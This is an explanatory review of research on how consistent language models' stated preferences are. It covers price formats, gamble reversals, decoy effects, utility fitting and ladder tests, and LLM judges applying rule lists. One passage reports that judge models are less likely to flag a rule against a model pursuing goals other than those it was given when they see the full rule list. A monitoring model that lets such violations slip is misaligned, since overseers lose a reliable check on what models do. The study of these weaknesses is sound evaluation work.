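The questions covered 19 flights, 21 apartments and 3 hotel rooms, with three short user descriptions for each kind of purchase. One renter, for example, mainly wants more space and will pay somewhat more for it. Each description and its set of items form a group, giving nine groups per model. Each of the six models answered 300 questions 15 times, for a total of 4,500 calls per model. Every call was separate, so the model could not see its earlier answers.

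### How far apart the dollar answers are

Five of the six models failed the global test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 failed it in four. The table gives the misfit as a percentage of the average listed price, followed by the share of comparisons that failed each local test. A clear reversal is a comparison in which the two formats favour opposite offers and neither result is likely to be due to chance.

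| Model | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels | Failed path test | Failed format test | Clear reversals between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
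| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen has the largest misfit for both flights and hotels, so its smaller number of failures doesn't show that it is the most consistent model. Its answers to the same question evidently varied more from call to call, which makes a persistent contradiction harder to detect. Someone choosing a model for this kind of work should consider both the size of the misfit and the number of rejections.

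The misfit for hotels is several times larger than for flights or apartments. Part of the difference comes from the design. Each hotel group has only 3 values to fit 23 average answers, whereas a flight group has 19 values for 38 answers and can absorb more disagreement. The usual statistical correction for this would raise Claude's misfit from 4.6% to 6.5% for flights and from 19.9% to 21.3% for hotels, so most of the gap would remain. The hotel offers were also more extreme. They combined ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, and there is little reason to expect a model to judge precisely what a half-star room at $1,000 is worth.

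Large errors in the dollar amounts rarely reversed a preference. Across all six models, the two formats produced clear preferences for different offers in 12 of 108 flight comparisons, 6 of 108 apartment comparisons and 1 of 72 hotel comparisons. When one offer is better by $500, an error of $150 leaves the order unchanged. A program that only picks the better of two offers would therefore usually make the same choice with either format, but the errors would fully affect a program that adds, subtracts or averages the amounts, for example to trade off price against travel time.

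Ford and colleagues also divided four simple changes, such as a longer flight or a larger apartment, into more and more steps. The sum of Claude's answers for the steps differed from its direct answer for the whole change by an average of 5.7% of the price with two steps and 17.1% with 16. For GPT-OSS, the difference grew from 8.3% to 36.2%. A small bias in each answer would produce this pattern, since 16 steps that are each $5 too high add up to an error of $80. Four changes are too few to establish how the error grows in general, but the results are a reason not to build a large valuation out of many small ones.

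The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show which format is closer to what a person would pay. It also used only one wording for each format, so some of the disagreement may come from the wording. People give inconsistent prices too. For a designer who would otherwise rely on people's own estimates, the useful comparison is between the model's inconsistency and theirs, which would require asking both the same questions.

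### If a dollar is not always worth the same

The tests rely on the assumption that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. Economists call this quasi-linearity. If the assumption is false, a person with coherent preferences can fail the tests.

Suppose a guest has $400, and the guest's satisfaction equals the quality of the room times the money left over. A good room has quality 8, a plain room has quality 2, and having no room counts as quality 1, so satisfaction without a room is 400. The guest would pay at most $350 for the good room, because that leaves $50 and 8 × 50 = 400, and at most $200 for the plain room, because 2 × 200 = 400.

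Suppose the good room costs $300 and the plain room $120. The item prices exceed these costs by $50 for the good room and $80 for the plain room, so the plain room appears better by $30. But the guest prefers the good room, which gives a satisfaction of 8 × 100 = 800, compared with 2 × 280 = 560 for the plain room. The good room could cost $30 more before the guest became indifferent. The good room's advantage is therefore −$30 according to the item prices and +$30 according to the pair question, although the guest has one fixed utility function and has made no mistake.

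Even a clear reversal between formats therefore shows only that no set of dollar values of the assumed kind fits the answers, and does not prove that the model attributes contradictory preferences to the user. Tight budgets could explain some of the hotel results, since a guest who mainly wants a low price may be unable to pay $1,000. They are less convincing as a general explanation, because rents of $1,400 to $3,400 a month also strain many budgets, yet most models had their smallest misfit on apartments.

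Software that subtracts a listed price from a stated value also makes the quasi-linear assumption. If the model's answers don't satisfy it, the software will miscalculate, whether the fault lies with the model or the assumption.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Psychologists have found a similar disagreement in people. An 80% chance of winning $10 and a 20% chance of winning $40 are both worth $8 on average, but the first is safer and the second has a larger prize. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people often chose the safer gamble and then put a higher price on the riskier one. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews this work and the attempts to explain it away. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set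 out to discredit the finding, but their participants reversed their preferences even more often when real money was at stake.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that asking people for a price draws their attention to the prize, because both are amounts of money. People start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of losing, but not by enough. This inflates the price of the riskier gamble most, since it needs the largest adjustment. Choosing between gambles has no such link to the prize or the chance of winning. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports a comparable reversal with delayed payments, where people tend to choose the earlier payment but put a higher value on the later one.

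A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on gambles of this kind. For each of 28 pairs, the models were asked in three separate calls which gamble they preferred, what price they would sell the safer one for, and what price they would sell the riskier one for. The gambles were presented in three ways, and each model was run at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. With ten repetitions and eight additional pairs as a check, this came to 25,920 calls.

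Let p be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and q the chance that a randomly drawn price for the safer gamble is higher than one for the riskier gamble, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is the chance that a randomly drawn choice disagrees with a randomly drawn pair of prices:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

If a model chooses the safer of two gambles 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, and the two answers are independent, its choice and its prices will favour different gambles 59% of the time (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59).

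Some of this disagreement could come from how the draws happen to be paired, but no pairing could give a rate below |p − q|, here 0.45. In every hundred pairs, the model chooses the safer gamble 80 times but prices it higher only 35 times. Even if all 35 of those answers are paired with choices of the safer gamble, the other 45 choices must be paired with answers that price the riskier gamble higher.

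When the chances were written as decimals, the inconsistency rate averaged over the four models was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest. A model that answered at random would be inconsistent 50% of the time, so the total rate is not enough to tell a systematic reversal from random answers. The direction of the disagreements is also needed, and the table compares it with Lichtenstein and Slovic's results. The last column is the share of choices that went to the safer gamble minus the share of cases in which that gamble was priced higher, which equals the difference between the first two columns.

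| Who answered | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher | Total inconsistent | Extra support for safer gamble in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, imaginary stakes, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 45.6% | 39.4 points |
| People, imaginary stakes, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 14.4 points |
| People, real stakes, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 27.3 points |
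| Models, lowest reasoning setting | 38.9% | 9.5% | 48.4% | 29.4 points |
| Models, highest reasoning setting | 25.4% | 5.3% | 30.7% | 20.1 points |

The totals for people and models are not strictly comparable, because the human figures pair each person's choice with the same person's prices, while the model figures pair choices and prices from independent calls. The last column does not depend on this pairing. By that measure, the models fall within the range of the human experiments, although the gambles were different.

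More reasoning mainly removed scatter. The lower bound fell from 34.2% to 27.1%, while the inconsistency above that bound fell from 14.2 points to 3.6. All four models improved, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The models rarely contradicted themselves on the eight check pairs, in which one gamble was plainly better. They could therefore compare gambles competently, and had trouble mainly when they had to weigh a better chance of winning against a larger prize. They may weigh the prize more heavily when asked for a price, as people seem to do, or they may have learned the pattern from texts about the famous experiments; the results fit both explanations.

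*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) recommends caution about all such comparisons because someone with a stable preference may make more random errors when stating prices than when choosing. If the errors are symmetric, p and q should be on the same side of one half, but they need not be equal. A model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 favours the safer gamble in both formats, but its inconsistency rate is 42%, with a lower bound of 30%. A model with p = 0.8 and q = 0.35 favours different gambles in the two formats, which is much stronger evidence of a reversal.

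O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments on people. Even under their strongest assumptions, only 20% of the experiments were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. The team then used data that linked each person's choices to the same person's prices. With some further assumptions about the errors, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of observations. But the deviations had no consistent direction. Choices were more cautious than prices in roughly half the sets and less cautious in the other half.

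Researchers can run the sharper test more easily on models, because repeated calls give both rates for the same model and pair of gambles. Unreliable pricing alone could in principle produce the average lower bound of 34%, but only if prices were far noisier than choices on nearly every pair. The share of pairs whose two rates fall on opposite sides of 50% would therefore be more informative than the average.

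### Scores, comparisons and rules

LLM judges can also be asked in two ways, either to score each answer separately or to compare two answers directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested both with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. The judge used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, so many answers tied. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were equal although a reference standard favoured one answer. When the judge compared these answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

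When a judge gives two answers equal scores but prefers one in a direct comparison, the two formats differ without seriously contradicting each other. The scores may be equal only because the scale the judge uses in practice is too coarse to show a small difference, and the direct comparison recovers some of the missing information. The contradiction is more serious when a judge scores A higher and then picks B in a direct comparison. Measures of agreement between formats should count these two cases separately.

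A judge may also have to decide whether a chatbot's answer breaks a rule. Developers can ask about each rule in a separate call or give the judge the whole list at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using six judges, 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The judge reaches different conclusions when it evaluates the same thing in two ways, which is the same problem as with preferences, although these verdicts concern violations.

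In one conversation, a parent asks a chatbot whether a 10-year-old can safely take melatonin for sleep. The chatbot says that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Liao and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this reply to break a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given the full list of rules, which included the same one.

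Liao and colleagues score a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. Breaking any rule counts as violating the whole list, so a judge's verdict on the list should equal the highest of the verdicts on the individual rules. The two differed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two randomly chosen rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

In one version of the test, the judges had to give a verdict on every rule in the list before the overall one, and the overall verdict almost always followed from the others. The inconsistency came from the verdicts on individual rules, which changed when the rules appeared in a list. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate inside the list, nearly always a lower one. Many of the largest changes were for rules about style, such as being concise or creative, but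 all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of a rule against pursuing goals other than those the model was given.

Part of the increase with longer lists follows from the definition, because a single false alarm is enough to make the two methods disagree on a conversation. If a judge raised one false alarm in every hundred separate checks and none when it read the whole list, the methods would disagree in 2% of conversations with two rules and in 44% with 57 rules. The increase therefore does not show that the judge treats each rule more leniently as the list grows.

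It is also unclear which format produces the wrong verdicts. Liao and colleagues describe the judges as more lenient when they see the whole list, but had no correct verdicts to compare them with. The judges may instead be too strict when they see one rule alone, since a judge asked only whether an answer is creative can find fault with almost anything. Context can also properly change how a rule is applied, as when a court reads a clause in light of the provisions around it. Liao and colleagues object that a judge model makes such adjustments without any indication, including to rules that its developers meant to be absolute.

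Requiring the judges to go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency in three of them and increased it in two. Training was more effective, and reduced Gemma 4 31B's inconsistency rate on new conversations from 71% to 38%. The model was trained to match its verdict on the list to its separate verdicts, but it could equally have been trained to do the reverse. Rewriting the rules also helped. Two revised lists, which stated priorities and exceptions explicitly, made Gemma consistent on a further 18% and 21% of conversations, but inconsistent on 4% where it had been consistent before.

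### Adding a third option

A choice between two options can also change when a third is added. Economists call the assumption that the odds of choosing A over B should not depend on the other options the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) points out that software relies on this assumption whenever it compares the probabilities a model gives in calls with different lists of options.

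The assumption that adding an option leaves the odds between existing options unchanged is not always reasonable. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter may still drive half the time and split the other half evenly between the buses. The odds of driving over taking the red bus have then gone from 1:1 to 2:1, although the commuter's preferences are unchanged.

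The assumption is much harder to reject when the new option is worse than both of the others, because then nobody should choose it and it takes no share from either. Buchanan and Foster used this design in their study of 12 models. They offered two investments, then added a third with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either. They measured stability as

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds between the original two. A score of 1 means that the odds did not move. The average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single menu, those scores would correspond to the odds changing by factors of about 15 and 1.2.

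A 15-fold change in the odds may not affect a model's choice. If a model favours A by 3,000 to 1 and the third option cuts this to 200 to 1, it will still pick A almost every time. The choice is likely to change only when the original odds are fairly even, which is why Buchanan and Foster describe the order of the models' preferences as more stable than their strength.

Ranking the models on this measure can also mislead, because Gemma's odds respond much more strongly than Llama's to any difference between investments. The same small disturbance therefore moves Gemma's odds further. Dividing each model's shift by Buchanan and Foster's estimate of its sensitivity gives the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of expected return for Gemma and about 4.1 for Llama. These conversions are rough because they start from average scores, but they suggest that the model with the best score was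 not the one whose valuations moved least.

Marketing researchers have long studied the decoy effect, in which shoppers switch to a product after seeing a third option that is clearly worse than that product but not clearly worse than its rival. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted this test to language models. A third option can also affect the choice without being useless, as in the compromise effect, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes. There, the new option makes one of the original two look like the middle choice.

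*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for PrefGraph, a program that tests choices for consistency, gives an example from job screening. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, read about an applicant with five years of relevant experience but no computer science degree. It chose to arrange a phone interview when the only other option was to put the application on hold, but chose the hold when rejection was added as a third option.

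Such reversals were uncommon, and their number varied by task. Across five office tasks, each with 250 three-option menus, PrefGraph counted 15 reversals for job screening, 9 for content moderation, 8 for purchasing, 3 for customer support and 2 for handling technical alerts. Some may be defensible, because an option's meaning can depend on the alternatives. If "hold" is the only alternative to an interview, it may amount to a polite rejection, but if the menu also includes rejection, "hold" means that the applicant is still being considered.

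Removing an answer option can also change the probabilities a model gives to the remaining options. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about how important family is. A model gives "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. After the researchers remove "not at all important", which had a very low probability, the figures become 75% and 15%.

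This inconsistency is more serious than the commuter's. The commuter could be following different rankings on different days, which economists represent with a random utility model. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) develops faster ways to check whether a set of choice rates fits such a model. If every choice follows some ranking, removing an option cannot lower any other option's share, so no mix of rankings can produce a fall from 84% to 75%.

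Models' choices can also change when the options stay the same but the description of the situation changes. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a pleasure and others as a practical necessity. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt suggested pleasure. Using larger models or having models write out their reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect.

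Much of this sensitivity may be appropriate. A shopper who is "considering an upgrade" has told the model something about what they want, and a good assistant should take it into account. Of the five details that Sun and colleagues varied, the source of the money gives the clearest test, because it indicates little about which product suits the shopper. The shopper paid with a gift card or from a checking account, and kept any leftover money in both cases. This detail had the smallest effect of the five, but the models still chose the expensive product 36% more often when the shopper paid with a gift card.

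## Do a model's stated values fit one coherent ordering?

A single ordering can predict more than 90% of the choices that large models make between possible states of the world. But when researchers make one of two options slightly better, models do not always become more likely to choose it. Both findings can hold for the same model, because an ordering can predict choices reliably when the options differ greatly in value but not when they are close. A large test on writing tasks found no sign that the ordering also affects what a model does.

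### How choices become values

Mazeika and colleagues put 500 outcomes to 23 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which date from 2024. For N outcomes, their procedure asks about 2N log₂ N pairs, which here comes to about 9,000, or 7% of all pairs. Each pair gets ten answers in each order. The researchers then fit the Thurstonian model from the opening section. With a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each outcome, the chance that x beats y is

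P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose x has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The denominator is 1, so x should win 84% of the time. If both standard deviations were twice as large, x would win only 69% of the time, although the means would be the same. A computer searches for the means and standard deviations that come closest to the observed win rates.

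To check the fit, Mazeika and colleagues hold back some pairs and use the fitted values to predict the model's choices between them. A prediction is correct if the model chose the outcome with the higher mean more often. They compare GPT-4o with a program that answers at random.

| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
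| Logarithm of the chance of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option. Random answers score 58.7% on average, because they seldom split evenly.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the chance of a cycle in a random triple falls below 1% for the largest models. The logarithms in their table are harder to interpret, because neither base 10 nor base e gives the 25% expected for random answers. Base 10 gives 33% for random answers and 2.5% for GPT-4o, while base e gives 62% for random answers. Cycles therefore seem rare, but the exact rate for GPT-4o is uncertain.

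The fit also improves with capability. Across models, accuracy on held-out pairs correlates at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow. A more modest explanation is that the questions measure preferences better in larger models. If a small model mostly picks by position, its averaged win rates will be close to 50%, and no ordering can predict whether they are above or below it.

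Evidence from inside the models counts partly against this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate an outcome's value from the numbers inside the network. The probes performed near chance for Llama 3.2 1B but approached the accuracy of the fitted values for Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that the larger model represents something like the ordering internally, though a probe also has more numbers to work with in a larger network.

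### What the questions may be measuring

The prompt asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, but does not specify that one outcome happens only if the other does not. A model can therefore treat the options as two pieces of news. Suppose the first option is that a hundred people survive an earthquake in Japan, and the second is that a hundred survive one in Denmark. The second implies that Denmark had an earthquake, which would be rare and alarming, so someone who values Danish and Japanese lives equally could reasonably prefer the first.

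This matters most for the finding that drew the most attention, which is that models implicitly trade lives in one country against lives in another at unequal rates. One reply is that the prompts deliberately compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, and that the threat they mention, terminal illness, exists everywhere and so adds little information. That removes much of the earthquake problem, but it does not show that the exchange rates would hold if the prompt spelled out what happens to the people in the other option. As with the dollar amounts in the previous section, the order of the options may be more stable than the size of the differences between them.

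Position effects raise another doubt. If a model picks whichever option is labelled A in both orders, its averaged win rate is 50%, and the fit treats it as indifferent. Defenders of the method say this is correct, since an indifferent model that is forced to choose has no other way to answer. This is plausible for close pairs, but less convincing if position also decides pairs that the model ranks clearly when it can explain its answer.

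### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. The accuracy on held-out pairs partly answers this objection, because random answers fail that test. But they also ask whether a model's values extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

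They started from a 510-outcome version of Mazeika and colleagues' list and kept the outcomes with a quality that could vary by degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote a seven-step "ladder" for each, with three worse versions below the original outcome and three better ones above it. MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, an online presentation of the study, gives an example about ten minutes of a person's life. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, the fourth is being happy, the sixth matches the happiest moment of the person's life, and the seventh exceeds it.

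GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders in three ways. It compared the steps in pairs, looked for changes in anything other than the intended quality, and ranked all seven steps at once. One hundred ladders passed. The second check was lenient. Only 9 ladders clearly changed nothing but the intended quality in all six moves from one step to the next. The evidence was inconclusive for another 115, and Ajayi and colleagues kept those that passed the other checks.

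Sixteen model configurations then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step, which should never fall as the steps get better. With 100 ladders, each configuration produces 3,000 curves. On average, only 59.5% of these curves never fell, although the models put the steps of a ladder in the right order 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly.

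In one case, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared steps of the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. It chose happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth. A fall like this can reveal a cycle. Suppose a model chooses mild happiness over the alligator 55% of the time, but ordinary happiness over the alligator only 45% of the time. If it also prefers ordinary to mild happiness, then it ranks ordinary happiness above mild happiness, mild happiness above the alligator, and the alligator above ordinary happiness.

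The cycle appears only if the win rate crosses 50%. If it falls from 90% to 80%, both kinds of happiness still beat the alligator, and the majority preferences still form a ranking. The fall does violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the better of two options to beat a third at least as often as the worse one does. The 40.5% of curves that fell therefore violate this condition, but the share that contain a cycle is probably smaller.

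### How much of the failure is in the measure?

Chance alone can make a curve fall. Suppose the true win rate rises evenly from 20% to 80% and a model gives 20 independent answers at each point. About one step in five would then show a fall, and most curves would contain at least one.

Ajayi and colleagues reduced this noise by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Repeated answers to one prompt should then be nearly identical, so the ten repeats add little information. Many win rates should be near 0%, 50% or 100%, where 50% means that the answer changed with the order of the options. A fall from 100% to 50% would show that the order decided the choice at the higher step, which is a weakness but not a cycle.

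Another measure of the overall trend is the R² from isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never changes direction. R² is the share of the variation that this curve explains. The models' curves averaged 0.932, far above the 0.27 to 0.53 that purely random seven-point curves would average. A curve can fail the strict test and still score almost perfectly. For example, win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 45, 75 and 90% include one fall, caused by a single answer out of 20, but have an R² of 0.997. One limitation is that a steadily falling curve also gets a perfect score.

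The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks for a rising trend, found one in 77.2% of curves. The test uses the individual answers, so it will overstate the certainty of each trend if the repeats are near copies of one another. Ajayi and colleagues also predicted held-out choices from the position of the step and the identity of the fixed statement. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder option and one in which it did not, the predictions rated the ladder option as more likely to be chosen in the first trial 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the steps were shuffled. The models clearly respond to the quality that the ladder varies.

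The strict test can also be too easy to pass. If a model always answered "A", the outcome at every step would win exactly half its comparisons, and the resulting flat curves would all pass. A model that always preferred saving a life to ten minutes of happiness, however intense, would also produce flat curves that pass, but these would reflect a consistent preference. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of curves without a fall, at 80.1% with reasoning, but its average win rate hardly changed along the ladders, and only 58.0% of its curves had a significant rising trend.

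The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. MINT Lab presents this as strong support for the view that base models contain many personas and that later training selects among them. But the researchers computed the base model's win rates from its word probabilities instead of counting answers. Such probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counts as a failure, while a chatbot that gives the same answer at neighbouring steps passes. The other 15 configurations average 62.8%.

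Ajayi and colleagues argue that ambiguous ladders cannot cause the failures, since the models order the steps correctly. This argument is stronger for some models than for others. Only six of the 21 pairs of steps on a ladder are neighbours, and these are the pairs that matter for a fall. An overall error rate of 2.7% could therefore mean an error rate of up to 9% on neighbouring steps. GPT-5.4 with reasoning has an overall error rate of 0.6%, so it can misorder at most about 2% of neighbouring steps. Yet 41.4% of its curves fell at least once, which would require a fall at about 8.5% of steps if falls were independent. Ambiguous ladders therefore cannot explain most of this model's falls.

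A more direct measure of cycles would count the curves in which a lower step clearly beats the fixed statement and a higher step clearly loses to it. Ajayi and colleagues define a similar check, which ignores win rates too close to 50% to classify. A high count would be much stronger evidence against coherent values than any number of small dips.

### Reasoning, size and subject

Six models ran both with and without reasoning, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers.

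| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a rising trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
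| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell in five of the six models, most of all in the smallest GPT-5.4, but it lowered the share with a rising trend in all six. Part of the gain may therefore come from curves that became flat. A model that reasons before answering may settle on firm priorities, such as lives before moods, so the exact step no longer matters. That would make its judgements more consistent, but it would not show that the model weighs close options any better.

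Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed both the smaller and the larger model in its family, with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model's values more coherent, but this is a guess based on one family of models. The results weaken the idea that coherence simply grows with capability, but they do not refute the trend Mazeika and colleagues found using a different measure and a wider range of models.

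The scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that random noise would affect all subjects equally, so the contradictions must reflect disagreements in the training text. But noise reverses more choices when the options are close in value, and close options may be more common in some subjects than in others. The samples are also small, with four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion.

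### Why a good fit can hide contradictions

Most pairs drawn from a long list are far apart in value, which raises the accuracy of a fitted ordering. Suppose a model ranks 500 outcomes and always follows that ranking when two of them are more than 40 places apart, but chooses at random when they are closer. Only 15% of pairs are that close, and the ranking would predict half of those choices correctly, so it would predict about 92% of choices overall. About 0.9% of triples would form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues report nearly the same accuracy for GPT-4o and nearly the same cycle rate for the largest models.

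If the same number of errors were spread randomly across pairs, about 7% of triples would be cycles. The actual rate is lower, which is evidence that the errors cluster among close outcomes, where they have little effect on the overall order. Ladders are built from close outcomes, so they test the part of the ordering that contributes least to overall accuracy. A model can therefore have high overall accuracy and still do badly on ladders.

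The contrast between "92% accurate" and "59.5% coherent" looks larger than it is because the two figures use different units. A curve with six steps has six chances to fail. If each step failed independently 8.3% of the time, or about one time in twelve, 59.5% of curves would have no fall, so the two figures don't necessarily mean that the studies disagree.

A curve can fall even when the underlying values are in the right order. As the opening section showed, the Thurstonian model allows the better of two options to win less often against a third if its value is more uncertain. On a ladder, unusual wording at one step could cause such a fall by making the value of that step more uncertain without lowering it.

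Averaging over comparisons with many other options also removes local dips. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, checked whether fitted values rise with the number of people or animals saved. The average rank correlation was 0.9998 across seven models and three kinds of outcome. This task was easier than comparing strong happiness with ordinary happiness, because saving 60 pandas is more obviously better than saving one. But each fitted value also draws on comparisons with many other options, whereas each of Ajayi and colleagues' curves depends on comparisons with only one.

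### Do the fitted values affect behaviour?

Beyond consistency, Mazeika and colleagues say that utility maximization shapes what models write. They tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and comparing the answers with the fitted values. Llama 3.1 8B named its highest-valued option 36.6% of the time, and larger models did so more often. This result links two ways of asking for a preference. It is weaker evidence of how models would act, since the fire is hypothetical and a model can easily tell that it is.

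Zhou and Ackerman attached the outcomes to work instead. They first fitted values for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, in four areas: people of different religions, people of different countries, animals, and public policies. The fits predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and never below 88.9%. The choices also passed checks for transitivity.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

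Across 8,400 pairs of texts, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for that text. More than half of all pairs were ties, which also suggests that the texts were similar.

The models wrote better when the prompt asked them to. Responses to a prompt with a plain instruction to make the greatest possible effort won 76.8% of comparisons against responses to the same prompt without it, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Describing the model as "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. The null result therefore can't be due to judges being unable to see differences or models already being at their limit. It also held when the gaps in fitted value were larger and, on the essays, when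 the models used reasoning.

A model might still ignore the sponsor because it does not believe the competition is real. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman used the same setting with harmful outcomes, which developers probably train models to avoid. After the researchers removed refusals, texts written with a stated harmful outcome won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no stated outcome. The models therefore noticed the stated outcome and could respond to it, though a trained aversion to harm may work differently from a mild preference between two acceptable outcomes.

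Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these methods do not find the kind of desires that motivate people and animals. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the models did not do better work in these tasks for outcomes with higher fitted values. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Developers train chatbots to do good work whoever benefits, so equal effort could be a success of that training. A test in which a model divides money or time between outcomes would be closer to the preferences that the questions are about. The seven models tested did not include the strongest ones available in 2026.

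A fitted utility can describe models' medical decisions, though imperfectly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, whether they would diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. They then found the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions. These penalties reproduced between 61% and 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The penalties that the models gave when asked directly reproduced only 24% to 60%. Some models almost always deferred, and a simple rule can reproduce that behaviour without showing much about how the model weighs the errors. Still, the gap suggests that a model's description of its values is an unreliable guide to its choices.

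### Must a next-word predictor have intransitive preferences?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that contradictions are unavoidable because of how language models generate text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then either outputs the most probable one (greedy selection) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. When asked to choose between A and B, it gives the likelier answer, which need not be the one with the higher value.

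Suppose that the model's probabilities reflect uncertainty between four rankings.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

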